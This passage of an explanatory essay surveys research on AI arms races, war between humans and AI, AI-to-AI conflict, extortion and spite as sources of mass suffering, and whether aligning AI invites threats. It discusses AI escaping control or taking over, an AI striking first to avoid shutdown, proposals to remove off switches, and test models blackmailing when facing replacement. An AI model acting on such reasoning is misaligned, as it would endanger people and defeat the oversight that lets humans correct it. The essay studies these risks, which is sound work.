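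It would also have reasons not to. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) points out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer a chance of American domination to a chance of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the think tank RAND, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy to disrupt because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

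Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in steps that may each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. But AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, so a company could cross that line gradually. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that fully automated research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time needed at months to years. They add that a vague line can still deter, since rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive a cyberattack must be before the United States responds with nuclear weapons.

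A determined state might carry on despite the threat of sabotage, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. They also worry that a state might bomb a data centre because of faulty intelligence, and that AI trained to police and defeat rivals might become more inclined to seek power.

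Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM more broadly by arguing that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM. They are right, but it doesn't follow that planning for sabotage makes the race safer. Talks about red lines and inspections of data centres look more promising, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept inspections without pressure from sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks. Such resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

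### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Supporters of racing treat the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing counts as defecting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this model but revise its payoffs, where only their order matters. They lower the payoff when both sides race because that would increase several risks, including nuclear war and loss of control. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

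| Outcome for a state | Value according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the revised values, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing therefore depends on getting the rival to hold back. They recommend shared safety research and agreements that each side can verify, enforced with penalties such as severe economic sanctions. They think deterrence deserves further study but cannot say whether it would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than a race would.

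Racing would look worse if states valued survival more highly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If the payoff when both states race were −5 instead of 1, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the state is worried enough about losing control.

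*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear alone will be enough. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 50% and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 120 when retaliation would cost 100, and more than 1,020 when it would cost 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore favour waiting, because a state that waits survives. In an AI race, a state that waits ends up with almost nothing if its rival builds an AI it can control, and shares in the ruin if the rival loses control. Holding back protects it only if this also makes its rival slower or more careful.

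A race to build more powerful AI could kill everyone even if no state attacked another. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argued that AI that does what its operators want would not greatly increase the chance of war. A commenter replied that AI might obey its operators only up to a certain level of power. Each government would then knowingly accept, say, 5% more risk from a more powerful system to keep up with its rival. Engineers might remove the visible warning signs and believe they had fixed the problem. This seems a more plausible way for rivalry between states to cause extinction than nuclear war, because an AI that escaped everyone's control could threaten people in every country.

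### People as bystanders in a war between AI systems

AI systems could also fight one another without trying to kill people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of long wars that no AI wins. For that to happen, AI systems would have to control weapons or industry that people could no longer switch off, and fail to settle a dispute. The fighting would cause extinction only if it also destroyed something that every surviving group of people needed.

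Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside cities, so attacks on AI systems could kill huge numbers of people nearby. AI systems would also have reason to attack one another's power stations and communications, which people rely on for food, clean water and medicine. But some farming and fishing communities could probably survive without power or communications. Killing them too would require lasting damage to the climate, air or soil.

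Human armies have a reason to avoid such damage because their own side also needs a habitable planet. As Critch and Krueger noted in ARCHES, machines do not need breathable air or complex food, so AI systems at war might accept damage that no sane government would. Biological weapons are less of a worry here because they do not harm machines, but if one AI relied on human workers, its enemy would have a reason to kill those workers.

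An AI that still needed people to run power stations and repair machines would undermine its own survival by making the Earth uninhabitable. Human extinction as a by-product of war between AI systems is therefore most plausible after machines can maintain their own industry. By then, people might have lost most of their control over events even without a war.

### War between humans and AI

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us. When the two sides are about equally powerful, both would lose by fighting and should prefer a settlement.

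Overconfidence could prevent a deal between humans and an AI, as it can between states. Suppose war would destroy 20% of everything in dispute. If humans put their chance of winning at 90% and the AI puts its own at 50%, humans will accept no less than 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and the AI no less than 40% (0.5 × 0.8). These shares add up to 112%, so no division would satisfy both.

Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a war, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. Researchers also have limited insight into how AI systems pursue their goals. Two sides could still settle if they shared the same uncertainty, but humans and AI may analyse the same evidence very differently, and both have reasons to bluff. Humans who think of AI as a docile tool may consider victory certain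 and see no reason to negotiate.

Even if the two sides agreed about the present, humans could not trust a deal to last if they expected the AI to grow much stronger. Goldstein thinks AI could gain power steadily as developers use more data and computing power, suddenly as new abilities emerge, or ever faster if AI systems improve themselves. Sudden gains may be the most dangerous, because Fearon found that rational parties can sometimes avoid conflict by bargaining when power shifts gradually.

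Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, while one that won even a limited right to improve itself would be stronger. Humans might therefore want to attack before the AI grew stronger, and the AI might want to attack before humans shut it down. Rendall and colleagues observe that each could have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

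A war could then be hard to contain. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from restraint only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will show restraint too. Schelling argued that human enemies get this confidence from obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They also spare each other's cities so that the enemy will spare theirs. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for their sparing ours.

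Even a total war would not necessarily kill everyone, and humans might win if the two sides were roughly equal in power. For humans to go extinct, the AI would have to win, be able to manage without people, and either want them gone or not care whether they survived. These conditions would be hard to meet, but war with AI still looks like the most likely of the three kinds of war to end in extinction. A bomb or a virus would have to reach everyone to cause extinction, whereas a victorious AI in permanent control could hunt down survivors for years or slowly take over the land they live on.

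### Making peace pay

Some of Goldstein's remedies follow from this account of why wars start. Better tests of AI capabilities would reduce disagreements about who would win, and limits on AI progress would make sudden shifts in power less likely. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might stop at its borders. Another idea, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computers.

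Other proposals would give AI systems more to lose by fighting. If AIs could own property and make enforceable contracts, they could profit from trade with humans. In the example above, the two sides together wanted 1.12 when there was only 1 to share. If peaceful trade were worth another 0.1 to each side, there would be 1.2 to share, and they could reach a deal despite humanity's overconfidence. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their own weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, and of the computing power they need to exist. An AI that felt secure would have less reason to risk a violent takeover. Humans would extend these rights gradually, as each side came to trust the other.

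But humans may soon have little to sell. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attributes people's influence over an AI to the resources they provide, such as labour and chips, and the harm they can do to it. An AI that could make its own chips and defend itself would need to offer people very little. Giving AIs inalienable rights to computing power would further reduce people's influence by taking away the off switch. Trade and property rights could therefore help keep the peace while the two sides are roughly equal, but they would do little to protect people from a far stronger AI.

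### Whether several powers are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome with a single dominant AI. With many AIs, about 10% would share those values, and humans might survive by joining a coalition, as small states do. But AIs built by similar methods might all fail in the same way, and then having more of them would not give humanity any allies.

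Clifton granted that a single power would have no equal to fight, but how much this matters depends on how likely that power is to be friendly. Suppose people had a 50% chance of surviving among many AIs at peace, and no chance if the AIs went to war. Many AIs would then be safer than a single AI with a 10% chance of being friendly, as long as the chance of war was below 80%. If the single AI instead had an 80% chance of being friendly, and people had a 90% chance of surviving among many AIs at peace, many AIs would be safer only if the chance of war was below about 11%. So the better we become at aligning AI, the stronger the case for a single power, provided that whoever controls it doesn't misuse it.

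Several powers would also have to keep the peace for as long as they existed. If the chance of a war that killed everyone were 1% a year, the total risk over a century would be about 63%. With a single power, more of the risk would come at the start, although its goals might also change later.

People may not get to choose between these outcomes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI attacks every potential rival as soon as it can. It ends up alone if the attack takes less time to prepare than its lead over the next AI plus the time that AI needs to prepare a defence. If its lead is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, it wins easily. If its lead is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the next AI's defence is ready 12 days before the attack. Keeping developers at similar levels of progress could therefore help several powers survive,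 but it could also make each developer more willing to risk losing control to get ahead.

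## How conflict could cause deliberate suffering on a vast scale

An AI that wants something from an opponent may have a use for suffering, unlike an AI that kills everyone to make room for solar panels. The most effective threat is usually the outcome the opponent most wants to prevent, and if the opponent cares about the welfare of others, that outcome may be their suffering. A threatener needs living hostages to keep its leverage, so a failed bargain could leave the victims alive for as long as the threatener chose.

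Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a simple example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy something Bob values, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives Alice more leverage for the same resources.

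### What would have to happen

For a threat like Alice's to cause suffering on a vast scale, the target must care about suffering, and the threatener must be able to inflict it on an enormous number of minds. The threatener must also have committed to carrying out the threat, and the target must refuse to give in.

Threatening to cause suffering becomes useful when at least one side in a conflict minds suffering, either because the AI itself does or because it serves people who do. Two AI systems that cared only about making paperclips would threaten each other's paperclips instead. This does not settle whether it is risky to build AI that shares human values.

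A sufficiently powerful AI could cause terrible suffering among the 8 billion people and many billions of animals now alive. But an s-risk would have to be far worse than anything in Earth's history, so it would probably require many more victims or a very long time. Digital minds could make both possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. For example, an AI might simulate people in detail to predict their behaviour and then delete them. Any suffering in these simulations would be a side effect, but Bostrom also wrote that an AI might hold conscious simulations hostage, threatening to mistreat them to blackmail outsiders.

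Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. Some think having a mind depends only on how a system processes information, so a faithful enough simulation of a person in pain would be in pain. Others think experience depends on something about living brains that computers lack. John Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. If the second group is right, carrying out a threat against digital minds would waste computing power without causing any suffering.

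The threat might still work, because the target has to decide without knowing whether the digital minds can suffer. If Bob thought there was a 20% chance that a certain kind of digital mind could suffer, he might treat a threat against a million of them as about as bad as a threat against 200,000 minds that certainly could. This doubt therefore lowers the expected suffering, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make threats.

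Committing to a threat is harder here than in ordinary extortion, because causing suffering on a vast scale uses up resources for as long as it continues, while breaking a window takes only a second. Once the target has refused, the threatener would usually do better to stop. It would continue only if it could not stop, had a reputation to protect, or wanted to go on for some other reason.

Finally, the target has to refuse the demand, perhaps because it thinks the threat is a bluff or because it has a policy of never rewarding threats. When that policy fails to deter someone, the hostages suffer the consequences.

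### Harm that needs no demand

Some agents would cause suffering without wanting anything in return. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Such an agent might want to harm everyone, members of a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes people purely to deter them is not spiteful in this sense.

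Spite is one of several conflict-seeking preferences, which reduce an agent's aversion to conflict or even make conflict attractive to it. Suppose again that A and B dispute a territory worth 100, that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. Suppose also that each side values the other's losses at a weight of 0.5, so that a loss of 10 to B is worth 5 to A. The figures below are illustrative.

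| Weight each side gives to the other's losses | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | Between 50 and 70 |
| 0.5 | Between 57 and 63 |
| 1 | None (at 60, both are indifferent) |
| 2 | None |

War destroys 20 in total, which normally gives the two sides a reason to settle. As spite increases, each side takes more satisfaction in the other's losses. When spite has a weight of 1, that satisfaction completely cancels out the side's own loss. Even at 0.5, two thirds of the bargaining range is gone, so smaller mistakes about strength or resolve would be enough to start a war.

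Vengefulness also makes threats easier to believe. In the earlier example of extortion, A would lose 2 by destroying B's records and B would lose 50. If A valued revenge at just 5% of B's loss, punishing a refusal would be worth 2.5 to A, more than the 2 it would lose. A would then want to carry out the threat if B refused, so it would need no binding commitment.

Clifton and colleagues describe another extreme, unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two such agents that preferred different settlements would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit to anything. Clifton and colleagues think pure spite and complete unforgivingness are unlikely, and are more concerned about milder versions. Unforgivingness may matter more for suffering than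 its rarity suggests, because an unforgiving agent has no reason to stop punishing its opponent.

### How training could select for spite

A developer could create a spiteful AI without wanting one. Suppose two agents are trained in a game where each would normally score 10, and one learns to spend 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, making the scores 9 and 7. If the developer keeps whichever agent scores higher, the destructive one is kept. If the developer instead compared each agent's score with what it could have earned peacefully, the destructive agent would be seen to have done worse, with 9 instead of 10. After enough training that rewards outscoring rivals, an agent might come to value harming them, since doing so has reliably led to success.

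The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as one of four routes to spite. Another is that spite can work as a commitment. An agent that others know to be spiteful can get its way in games like Chicken, because they expect it to accept a crash. Training might therefore favour spite even though the agent seldom has to act on it. This requires others to be able to see what the agent wants, and a footnote in the Center's report cites a 2007 result that selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. Letting AI systems read one another's goals would make cooperation easier, but it could also make threatening goals advantageous.

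AI systems could also learn spite from people. A model trained to imitate human negotiators, or to satisfy human judges, might pick up their tendency to take revenge. According to a 2019 review that the Center cites, people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. In economic games, for example, they punish partners they know they will never meet again. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent future offences.

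Finally, an AI may generalise badly from its training. Suppose that agents in training learn to cooperate until someone cheats and then to punish the cheat forever. If the threat works perfectly, nobody cheats and no agent has to carry out the punishment. The agents then have no reason to learn a milder punishment, because the harsh one has never hurt them. After deployment, the first misunderstanding could start a punishment that never ends. A network may also learn a general desire to punish more easily than a careful rule about when punishment is useful.

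The argument for each route is plausible, but there is little evidence that AI systems have become spiteful in any of these ways. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* observed that language model training had not so far included competition between agents. In Anthropic's blackmail test, no model blackmailed anyone unless it faced replacement or a conflict over goals, which is some evidence against a general wish to do harm. The risk would be greater if developers began training many agents against one another and keeping only the winners.

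Developers could avoid some of this with little effort by scoring agents on absolute instead of relative performance, using fewer zero-sum games, and filtering vengeful examples out of human feedback. Testing for spite would be harder, because developers will sometimes want AI systems to punish cheating, and useful punishment can look the same as spiteful punishment.

The precautions would matter most if alignment failed, but it isn't clear that they would work in that case. For them to work, developers would have to predict what motives an AI acquires early in training, and those motives would have to shape the goals it ends up with. The Center is not confident that either is possible. It recommends further work mainly because an AI will tend to preserve its own goals, so a small influence on them might last.

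### Cruel and fanatical people in control of AI

Some people already have the motives that training might give an AI by accident. Another commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cited a 2018 study of 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and sadism (0.59). *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses what such people might do with advanced technology. After a group of men plotted to kill him in 1944, Hitler had their hangings filmed and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. A ruler like that with an obedient AI could inflict suffering on far more people, and if the AI also secured the ruler's power permanently, nobody would be able to intervene.

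Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders would also make ordinary bargaining more dangerous, because they are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise. An AI might inherit these habits from them. The evidence is weaker than the examples suggest, because historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders are linked to the conditions that raise long-term risks, and they call their specific scenarios speculative.

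Fanatics who do not enjoy cruelty may still inflict suffering because they believe their enemies deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) reports a survey of such beliefs among 3,082 adults in six countries, 1,084 of whom met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. One statement in the survey was that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% of respondents agreed, and also said that they wanted the worst people to suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% gave all three answers.

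These numbers probably overstate how many people would act on such a belief. The questions were abstract, many respondents contradicted themselves, and people paid to answer online surveys may do so without much thought. The sample did not represent the six populations, and some of the differences between countries may come from translation. But the danger depends less on how common the belief is than on whether people in power hold it. Even a belief held by one person in a thousand could be catastrophic if one of those people controlled a very powerful AI.

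Fanaticism can also make it harder to prevent such an outcome through bargaining. Althaus and co-authors suggest that people find fanatics' threats more credible than their promises. A heretic will readily believe that a fanatic is willing to kill heretics, but has less reason to believe a promise of safety. A target that believes the threat but not the promise has little reason to comply. Fanatics may also be more likely to refuse when others threaten them, since many regard compromise over sacred values as betrayal.

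Merely selfish actors are easier to deal with than actors who value suffering itself. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus gives the example of a company whose most efficient way of training AI causes suffering. Altruists could pay the company to use a slightly less efficient method, and both sides would be better off. Someone who values the suffering itself would want much more in return, and might not agree at any price. Paying could also lead others to pretend to want suffering to collect the same payment, a drawback the example leaves out.

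### How much of the future's value threats could destroy

Moorhouse and MacAskill came to consider threats while looking for reasons to be hopeful about the very long run. They doubt that everyone will come to agree about what is good, but think that groups with different values might trade. For example, most people might want a comfortable civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. If the minority took the other galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. But groups that are free to bargain can also threaten each other.

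How much this matters depends on how much worse a given quantity of resources can make the world than it could otherwise make it better. Suppose that resources spent on carrying out a threat do k times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If a share s of all resources goes to executed threats and the rest goes to good uses, the total value of the future, as a fraction of its maximum, is

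(1 − s) − ks.

This falls to zero when s = 1/(1 + k). The table is simple arithmetic and makes no forecast.

| Harm relative to good (k) | Value left if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Share at which half the value is gone | Share at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use almost the same numbers. If 1% of resources go to the worst possible threats, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value when good and bad count equally, but its value falls below zero when bad counts 100 times as much as good.

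The claim that rare executed threats could take most of the future's value depends on a high k. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, says in a footnote that suffering should probably get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, executed threats would have to use about 5% to 10% of all resources to destroy half the future's value. That is a large share for something that rational agents are trying to avoid.

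Even someone who weighed suffering and happiness equally could face a high k, because extreme suffering might take fewer resources to produce than equally intense happiness. The table also assumes that people put all the other resources to the best possible use, but MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will be only 5% to 10% as good as it could be. If the remaining resources achieved a tenth of their potential, there would be much less value to offset the suffering, and the total would fall to zero at a share of about 9% when k is 1, 1.1% when k is 9, and 0.1% when k is 99.

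Some moral views cannot fit into a table like this. One such view adds up the good and the bad separately, and holds that there is a limit to how good the world can be but not to how bad it can be. Once a civilisation has reached that limit, more happiness adds no value, while every additional executed threat makes things worse. On this view, a large and rich future could easily be bad overall.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and that preventing such threats is worth a good deal of effort even if it requires sacrifices. They say that threats could make some futures worse than extinction. They add that even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values could gradually lose most of their resources to others, because they may be less willing to make threats. They show how much depends on k and s, but they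 admit that they have not studied threats in much depth, and they do not estimate how large s is likely to be.

### Why rational agents might still do it

Executed threats should be uncommon, because carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off. Capable agents should therefore either avoid making threats that will fail or settle before carrying them out. But this doesn't show that s, the share of all resources used by executed threats, is close to zero. A threat that takes few resources to carry out can be worth making even if most targets refuse. Suppose, as an illustration, that the parties set aside 5% of all resources to back up their threats and carried out one threat in five. Executed threats would then use 1% of all resources, which is enough to cancel out the rest of the future if k is 99.

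The argument that rational agents wouldn't carry out their threats is stronger when the punishment is very long. Even a threatener that has to carry out its threat would prefer to do as little as its commitment allows, and would welcome any later agreement that let it stop. The suffering would reach a vast scale only if the threatener had irrevocably committed itself to an enormous punishment. A careful agent would avoid such a commitment unless it was very confident that the threat would succeed. The worst cases therefore seem more likely to come from unforgiving agents, or from agents that committed themselves before they could think carefully. The argument doesn't apply to spiteful agents, because they want to inflict the suffering.

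Agents that foresaw these losses might also agree to outlaw threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether everyone would accept such a law or whether it would last. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it. Today's laws against blackmail and extortion still permit many ways of pressuring people, and drawing a line that all sides regard as neutral may be very difficult.

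### Is the scenario too speculative to count?

A broader objection is that the scenario requires too many unlikely things to happen. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.01%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since an AI powerful enough to create huge numbers of minds might well also be able to bind itself.

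This scenario is worth taking seriously because several parts of it are familiar. People take hostages, regimes torture their enemies on a large scale, and nuclear powers keep the peace partly by threatening to kill millions of civilians. The new parts are minds that someone can create in large numbers and commitments that nobody can undo. Such minds may turn out to be impossible if computers cannot support experience. The scale of the suffering is not enough reason by itself to take the scenario seriously, because any sufficiently terrible story would then deserve attention, including stories that contradict one another.

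This seems enough to justify precautions that require little sacrifice, such as not selecting AI agents for beating their rivals, but it is weaker support for ranking agential suffering above every other danger. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects that making good futures better is generally more valuable work, partly because reliable ways of reducing s-risks are so hard to find. He says this judgement is far from certain.

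The subject is also harder to check than most. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that there is very little public writing on threats, and that researchers hesitate to publish because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. That caution is reasonable, but it means these arguments have had less outside criticism than the arguments about extinction.

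## Does caring about human values make an AI a target for threats?

Extortion works only if the target cares about what is threatened, so an AI that cared about suffering would give its enemies a reason to cause it. People who work on AI alignment hope that an AI with human values will protect us, but those values might also make us useful as hostages.

The argument has five steps:

1. A threatener does best by threatening whatever its target would give up most to prevent, as long as the harm is cheap to inflict.
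2. A value-aligned AI cares about the welfare of minds, so it would give up a great deal to prevent suffering.
3. Threats against a value-aligned AI will therefore often be threats to cause suffering.
4. Some of these threats will fail, and threateners will carry out some of the failures.
5. So giving an AI human values creates a possible cause of agential suffering that would not exist if the AI cared about something else.

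The cruelty of the threats would depend on how the AI ranks bad outcomes. Suppose a rival could either kill a million people or torment them for years, using the same resources. If the AI considers the torment 20 times as bad as the deaths, it will concede up to 20 times as much to prevent it, so the rival has a reason to threaten torment. If the AI considered the two equally bad, the rival would gain nothing by threatening torment instead of death.

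Now suppose the target is an AI that wants only paperclips and has 10 billion of them. A rival demands a power station and threatens to melt a billion paperclips. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the AI loses a tenth of everything it cares about, but the melting causes no suffering. People living near the factory might die in the fighting, but neither side would gain anything by hurting them. However, the same AI might already have killed everyone to get more steel.

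### Four kinds of AI

Real systems may be neither perfectly value-aligned nor completely indifferent, and threats would work differently against each kind.

| | What others could threaten | Who could make the threat | What carrying it out would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent AI**, which wants only paperclips | Its paperclips, its equipment and its existence | Rival AI systems, and people who can still damage it | Destroy things that matter to nobody else, though bystanders might die |
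| **Partly aligned AI**, which has a distorted version of human values | Whatever it cares about, which may include some minds and not others | Rival AI systems, and people who understand its goals | Perhaps cause suffering, on a scale that is hard to predict |
| **Intent-aligned AI**, which tries to do what its overseers want | Whatever its overseers care about | The overseers' enemies, with or without AI of their own | Cause suffering, if that is what the overseers most want to prevent |
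| **Value-aligned AI**, which has human values as its own goals | The welfare of any mind that can suffer | Any agent that can capture or create such minds | Cause deliberate suffering, perhaps on a vast scale |

A threat against an intent-aligned AI targets the people who control it. Most governments care far more about their own citizens than about strangers, and few would give up territory to protect digital minds on someone else's computers. A value-aligned AI might care about all minds equally, in which case a threatener could create new minds to use as hostages whenever it needed them.

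An intent-aligned AI could also help people make threats. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment will probably make the world less safe, because malicious people will find AI easier to control. Kirk-Giannini responds to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* and is sceptical of this conclusion. Yum's concern seems relevant to extortion, since an extorter would want an AI that obeys. But an AI that doesn't obey anyone could make threats for its own purposes.

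A partly aligned AI is the hardest case to assess. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering discusses "near misses", in which developers get alignment slightly wrong, and warns that some of them could produce astronomical amounts of suffering. For example, an AI might want to create as many humanlike minds as possible but misunderstand what makes their lives worth living. It could fill whole planets with miserable people even if no one threatened it. A rival that carried out a threat to delete those people would end their suffering. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk cited near misses as one reason people focused on s-risks might be more wary than others of some alignment work.

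### An argument about darts

In the Effective Altruism Forum question *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, Michael St Jules (2021) asked whether AI safety work might do harm by preventing extinction. Some futures where AI kills everyone might contain very little suffering. The AI might have no use for conscious minds, and if nobody who cared about suffering were left, threatening to cause it would gain nothing. St Jules reasoned that most safety work that reduces some s-risks also makes extinction less likely, and could therefore increase other s-risks.

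Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, replied by comparing the design of an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and it scores very high. Some other parts of the board score very negatively, because an AI whose goals are close to what people want could cause terrible suffering. A dart that misses the board is an AI with a random goal, and it scores zero. Minds that suffer are a very specific arrangement of matter, so such an AI would almost certainly not create any, unless the AI itself could suffer.

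If most AIs would otherwise end up with random goals, safety research could do harm by producing more AIs whose goals partly match human values. Byrnes thought it was wrong to start by assuming random goals. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, so they will try the obvious methods even if they have never worried about a catastrophe. Byrnes expected those methods to make an AI's goals roughly but not exactly right, in which case further safety research would bring them closer to what its developers intend. Byrnes noted that this depended on the type of AI, and that researchers who expect other types might think random goals more likely.

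Some invented numbers illustrate why this disagreement matters. Suppose a tenth of the darts that hit the board but miss the bullseye land in a very bad area. The last column adds a 5% chance that a bullseye leads to mass suffering because a rival threatens the AI and carries out the threat.

| Alignment effort | Misses the board | Hits the board outside the bullseye | Hits the bullseye | Very bad outcomes | Very bad outcomes, including threats |
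|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.95% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Great | 5% | 25% | 70% | 2.5% | 6% |

Without threats, very bad outcomes become more common and then rarer as effort increases. Reducing Suffering compares alignment research to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. Byrnes in effect argued that we are already in the middle row, where more effort helps. But if a bullseye has more than about a 4% chance of ending in mass suffering through threats, going from moderate to great effort no longer reduces the total. The table is unfair to Byrnes in one respect, because rivals might also threaten partly aligned AI systems, which would make the middle row worse.

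St Jules doubted that aligning an AI more closely with human values would reduce s-risks, even if the AI were certain to be at least roughly aligned. An AI closer to human values might want to create many more minds, and might face greater risks from conflict with others. However, St Jules was not confident that closer alignment would increase s-risks.

Byrnes conceded part of this, saying that an AI that fully shared human values would have two potential sources of s-risk that other kinds of AI would not: threats from other AI systems, and an error that reverses its goals, so that it maximises what it should minimise. In 2019, for example, a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the training goal of a version of the language model GPT-2, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. Byrnes thought reversed goals were less of a problem than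 they sound, and St Jules thought that reversals caused by random hardware faults were unlikely and easy to avoid. Threats therefore look like the more serious problem.

Byrnes also questioned whether anyone was really trying to build such an AI, since some well-known researchers preferred to aim for systems with limited tasks. Byrnes later called this reply an overstatement. Byrnes thought that safety research includes finding out whether giving an AI full human values is a good idea, and may conclude that it is not. St Jules replied that this research is hard to separate in practice from building such an AI, because work on how machines can learn human values may help somebody build one even if most researchers have decided that it is too dangerous.

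They also disagreed about how to act under so much uncertainty. St Jules thought the possible benefits and harms were so hard to estimate that reasonable people could disagree about which were larger. Byrnes compared the situation to two equally skilled teams who receive the rules of a new board game an hour before they play. One team studies the rules and the other watches television, and most of us would bet on the team that studied. The analogy is persuasive when everybody agrees on what counts as winning, but it is less helpful here because St Jules worried that research could make extinction less likely and extreme suffering more likely.

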